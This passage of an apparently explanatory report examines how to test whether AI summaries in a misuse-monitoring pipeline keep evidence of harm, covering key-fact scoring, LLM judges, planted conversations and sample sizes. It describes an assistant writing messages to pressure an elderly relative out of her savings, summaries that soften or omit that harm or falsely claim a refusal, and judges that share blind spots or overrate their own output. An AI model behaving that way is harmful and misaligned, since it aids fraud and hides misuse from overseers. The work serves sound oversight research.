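2. Compare each key fact with the summary, and record which sentences, if any, convey it.

The results give three scores:

faithfulness = summary sentences without errors / all summary sentences

completeness = key facts conveyed by the summary / all key facts

conciseness = summary sentences that convey a key fact / all summary sentences

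For the savings conversation, the key facts could be that the user asked for messages to pressure someone, the target was an elderly relative, the purpose was to get her savings, and the assistant wrote the messages. One of the five summaries from that example is a refusal by the summarizer, which doesn't describe the conversation and so belongs in a separate count. The other four would score as follows.

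| Summary | Faithfulness | Completeness | Conciseness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful | 1/1 | 4/4 | 1/1 |
| Softening | 1/1 | 0/4 | 0/1 |
| Omission | 1/1 | 0/4 | 0/1 |
| Fabrication | 0/1 | 3/4 | 1/1 |

Checking only for false statements would miss both the softened summary and the one that omits the harm, but comparing them with the key facts catches both. The two get the same score, so a person still has to read them to tell which one softens the harm and which one omits it.

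The fabricated summary scores well on completeness even though it contains the false statement that the assistant declined. A monitoring team could therefore mark some facts as essential and fail any summary that omits one of them, regardless of its average score.

Song and colleagues compared human judgments of news summaries with scores from GPT-4-turbo, a 2023 model. The table shows correlations, where 1 is perfect agreement. The last column compares how the model and people ranked whole summarization systems.

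| Score | Individual summaries | Ranking of systems |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | 0.83 | 0.95 |
| Completeness, with key facts written by people | 0.69 | 0.95 |
| Completeness, with key facts written by a model | 0.57 | 0.91 |
| Conciseness, with key facts written by people | 0.51 | 0.88 |

The method is therefore much better at choosing between two summarizers than at deciding whether a particular summary is complete. Letting a model write the key facts also made the completeness scores less accurate. For monitoring, people who investigate misuse should write the lists of key facts, at least for the test set.

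Much of the method's success seems to come from the list of key facts. When the researchers asked GPT-4 to rate completeness from 1 to 5 without a list, its ratings had a correlation of only 0.30 with human judgments. Giving it the key facts raised the correlation to 0.55.

When the model judged single sentences, its balanced accuracy was 86.4%. It was much worse at naming the type of error, choosing the right one of seven 42% of the time on average. A company could use such a judge to find faulty summaries, but it shouldn't trust the judge to identify the type of error. Song and colleagues tested mainly on news and left toxicity for later work, so nobody knows how well these figures carry over to conversations about misuse.

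### Stronger methods from 2025 and 2026

Later researchers have improved both the key facts and the checking. In *Towards Multi-dimensional Evaluation of LLM Summarization across Domains and Languages*, Min, Lee and colleagues (2025) chose categories of key facts for each kind of text, such as the user's requests, the price and the confirmation for a booking conversation, or decisions and proposals for a meeting. Two specialists preferred the resulting lists of key facts to those from a general method 75% of the time.

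Zhou and colleagues checked short statements instead of whole sentences, which suits summaries as brief as Clio's. The fabricated summary of the savings conversation contains about four statements, and three are right, so it would score 75% for faithfulness instead of zero.

Their method also gives more consistent results. Across three runs, agreement on completeness was 0.98, compared with 0.85 for FineSurE. The best of seven judge models, DeepSeek-V3.2, closely matched human judgments of whether a summary contained a key fact, with an F1 score of 0.96. It was less reliable at judging whether the conversation supported a statement, with a balanced accuracy of 87%, though GPT-4o scored only 77%. The two measures aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that models are better at finding a listed fact than at spotting an unsupported statement. This is encouraging for tests of sanitizing,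 which mostly look for missing facts.

The cost is modest. Zhou and colleagues spent about $2,300 on model calls for 50,400 summaries, or less than five cents each. However, they used English conversations and didn't choose them for harmful content.

Asking a model whether a summary leaves anything out may not be a reliable substitute for the list. *AbsenceBench* (2025) tested whether models could identify what had been removed from a text, and they did poorly. They did worse when less was missing, so they may struggle to notice one missing request in a long conversation. Marking the gaps with placeholders helped considerably. A key fact may help in a similar way, because it gives the model something definite to look for.

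Summaries of medical records can also omit important details. In *OmitEHR*, Lin and Welch (2026) trained a model on summaries that clinicians wrote before language models were common. The model learned which sentences in a patient's notes clinicians tend to include, and it flags such sentences when a new summary doesn't cover them. It predicted the important sentences better than a language model that had only received instructions, and checking a summary cost between 3 and 13 cents. A monitoring team with enough case notes from its investigators could try the same approach.

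Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026), in *COVERAGE-TRACE*, took a more unusual approach, which changes the source and leaves the summary alone. In the savings conversation, one could replace the 84-year-old aunt with a 40-year-old brother and ask how likely a model would now be to write the same summary. "An elderly relative" should become much less likely, while "a family member" should hardly be affected. The measure is:

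Δ = ℓ(S | X) − ℓ(S | X′)

Here X is the original text, X′ is the altered one, and ℓ is the model's average log-probability per token of the summary S. A small Δ suggests that the summary doesn't depend on the fact, and so probably omits it.

The researchers tested this on 80 pairs of meeting summaries, in which one summary included a fact and the other left it out. When the method averaged over several replacements for each fact, it ranked the summary that omitted the fact above the one that included it 76% to 83% of the time, depending on the model. The best method that used only the text did so 64% of the time, and chance is 50%.

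But Δ also changes when someone rewords the source without changing its meaning. After the researchers corrected for this, results from single replacements fell to between 59% and 62%. This is a serious weakness for detecting softening, which depends on judging whether different words still carry the same meaning. For now the method is more useful as a second check than as a replacement for key facts.

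### When the judge shares the summarizer's blind spots

A judge can misread a conversation in the same way as the summarizer, as Clio's concern score might with the savings fraud. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) documents this kind of failure in models that grade other models' answers. Judges marked wrong answers as correct when they had made the same mistake themselves, so they overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially models from the same company.

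Checking summaries with another company's model, or several, may not help much. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that when judges chose the better of two answers, those from different providers were about as correlated as those from the same provider. In up to 28% of comparisons, counting every judge's vote as independent evidence made a difference between two systems look significant when a more careful test did not. Approval from five models may therefore be little stronger evidence than approval from one that a summary keeps the harm.

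The paired test provides some protection because the company already knows that all 400 conversations are harmful. If a model had done the judging in the invented example, it would have missed the harm in 40 of the full conversations, including 32 where it also missed the harm in the summary and eight where it found the harm only in the summary. Those 32 would have gone unnoticed in ordinary traffic, but here the company can use them to see where the judge is weak. If most of the 40 are affectionate frauds, people should judge that category instead of the model.

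Companies can also test a judge with deliberate errors. To test the model that screens Clio's output for private information, Tamkin and colleagues took harmless cluster descriptions and inserted fictional private details into some of them. The model classified 98% of 1,237 examples correctly. Companies could test a judge of sanitizing the same way, by softening some faithful summaries, adding false claims of refusal to others, and counting how many of the changes the judge detects.

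A judge also needs testing in each language and for each task. Min and colleagues compared four models' scores with human judgments in English and Chinese. For faithfulness, Llama 3.1 70B's correlation with human judgments was 0.55 in English and 0.41 in Chinese. For completeness, Qwen 2.5 72B's correlation was higher in Chinese (0.76) than in English (0.65). *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (2026) found that the best safety judge in one language isn't always the best in another, and that a model's general ability doesn't predict how well it judges.

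Min and colleagues also found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet overrated its own summaries, while Llama 3.1 70B underrated its own. Because the bias varies by model, a company can't correct for it with a standard adjustment and has to compare each judge's ratings with people's ratings.

Human raters also make mistakes, and help from a model can make their ratings worse. In an older dataset that Min and colleagues examined, annotators saw one model's opinion before deciding whether a sentence was accurate. In 95% of the wrong annotations, the annotator had agreed with the model. Min and colleagues instead showed annotators arguments for and against the sentence, along with a third model's review. The balanced accuracy of the human labels was 93% with this method and 80% in the older dataset. The two datasets differ in other ways, but raters in a sanitizing test should probably form their own opinion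 before they see any model's.

Sentence-level checks by small models need particular care. *Averaging Bias* (2026) compared model judges with a human annotator on 492 summary sentences. Qwen3-32B disagreed with the annotator on 10% to 14% of sentences, depending on the dataset, and Llama 3.1 8B on up to 29%. If a summarizer distorts only 2% of its summaries, either judge's mistakes could easily outnumber the distortions.

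### Planting known conversations in a full run

Even when a summary mentions a harm, the conversation can end up in a large cluster with a harmless-sounding title. To test the whole pipeline, a company can mix conversations it knows are harmful with real ones and check whether the harm is still visible in the final output. Unlike Clio's published test on concerning conversations, this shows whether harmful conversations get lost among harmless ones.

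Suppose a company plants 100 harmful conversations. The summaries of 74 make the harm clear, and 61 of those are in clusters whose titles also name it. Analysts who don't know about the test then select clusters that contain 55 of the 61. Summarization lost 26 conversations, clustering and naming lost 13, and the analysts overlooked 6, so the company should work on the summarizer first.

It could then repeat the run with human-written summaries of the 26 lost conversations. If most of them reach a cluster with an accurate title, better summaries would solve the problem. If they still don't, the clustering needs work too.

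The number of planted conversations affects the result. A hundred versions of one fraud may form their own cluster, while five would be grouped into a larger one. Separate runs with 5, 20 and 80 versions would show roughly how common a fraud has to be before analysts can see it. A company would want to keep that threshold secret, for the same reason that Anthropic doesn't publish its values of k.

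The planted conversations need labels so that staff can find them afterward and remove them from usage statistics. These labels must not appear in any text the models read. The run should also include harmless conversations that resemble the harmful ones, to show how many innocent users would end up in an alarming cluster.

### How many conversations are enough

A summarizer that passes every test may still fail in real use, and the size of the test determines how often. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of no failures in n independent conversations is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest failure rate that is still reasonably consistent with a perfect result:

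(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

With no failures in 300 conversations, the company can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 1%. A single failure would raise that limit to about 1.6%. To lower the limit to 0.1%, the company would need about 3,000 conversations without a failure.

These numbers apply to each category separately. A test with 300 conversations in ten equal categories has only 30 about weapons, and even if the summaries of all 30 keep the harm, the true failure rate for weapons could still be nearly 10%. Lowering that limit to 1% in every category would take 3,000 conversations. Most companies will have to choose a few categories where a missed case would be especially serious and test those most thoroughly.

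The conversations must also differ from one another, because three hundred versions of one bomb request with only the names changed provide little more evidence than a handful. The limit applies only to conversations like those in the test, so a perfect score on explicit requests in English doesn't show whether summaries keep the harm when it is expressed through euphemisms in Georgian.

### Repeating the test after a change

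A company should run the test again whenever it changes the model, the prompt or the temperature. Even a sensible change can make summaries worse. When Peters and Chin-Yee asked models to avoid inaccuracies, the summaries contained broader conclusions. The company should run the old and new summarizers on the same conversations so that it can compare them directly with McNemar's test.

Small differences between prompts are hard to confirm. Suppose a new prompt loses nine harms that the old one kept and recovers three that the old one lost. With only 12 changes, an exact version of the test shows that a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about 15% of the time, so the new prompt may not be worse. The company should test more conversations before it decides, and read the nine new losses in the meantime. If all nine involve the same kind of fraud, the new prompt may have a real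 problem with that fraud even if the overall difference is not statistically significant.

Evaluators should recount refusals in every category when they test a new model, because it can soften less and refuse more. They should also hide some test conversations from the people who write the prompts. Otherwise the writers may adjust the wording until it works on those conversations, and the score will rise without any improvement on real traffic.

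Running both summarizers on a sample of real traffic during the changeover would also help analysts interpret trends. If the new one finds a third as many frauds as the old one in the same conversations, they will know that the change of summarizer caused the drop, not a change in user behavior.

### Privacy, distress and artificial harms

A test with human raters requires people to read some of the private and disturbing conversations that companies use systems like Clio to avoid reading. Invented conversations avoid the privacy problem because they involve no real users. Public collections such as WildChat are another source, although they differ from a company's own traffic. To test summaries of real private conversations, a company could start with cases its investigators have already opened, so that no one else's messages are exposed.

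Having a model judge all the pairs first can reduce how much distressing material people read. In the invented test, people would then read the 106 pairs where the model's answer changed and a random 50 of the other 294, or 156 pairs instead of 400. The random sample is necessary because any kind of harm that both the judge and the summarizer miss would be among the pairs where the model's answer stayed the same.

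A test that uses only invented conversations may be too easy. Someone inventing a fraud tends to make it obvious, while a real fraudster has reasons to be vague. Writers can reduce this problem by basing conversations on closed cases and changing the details.

A company can also compare the invented conversations with the real ones. If raters recognize the harm in 99% of the invented conversations but only 85% of the real ones, the invented harms are more obvious, and the summarizer's score on them probably overstates how well it keeps real harms. Fifty real conversations would be enough to reveal a large gap, such as summaries that keep 95% of the invented harms but only 70% of the real ones.
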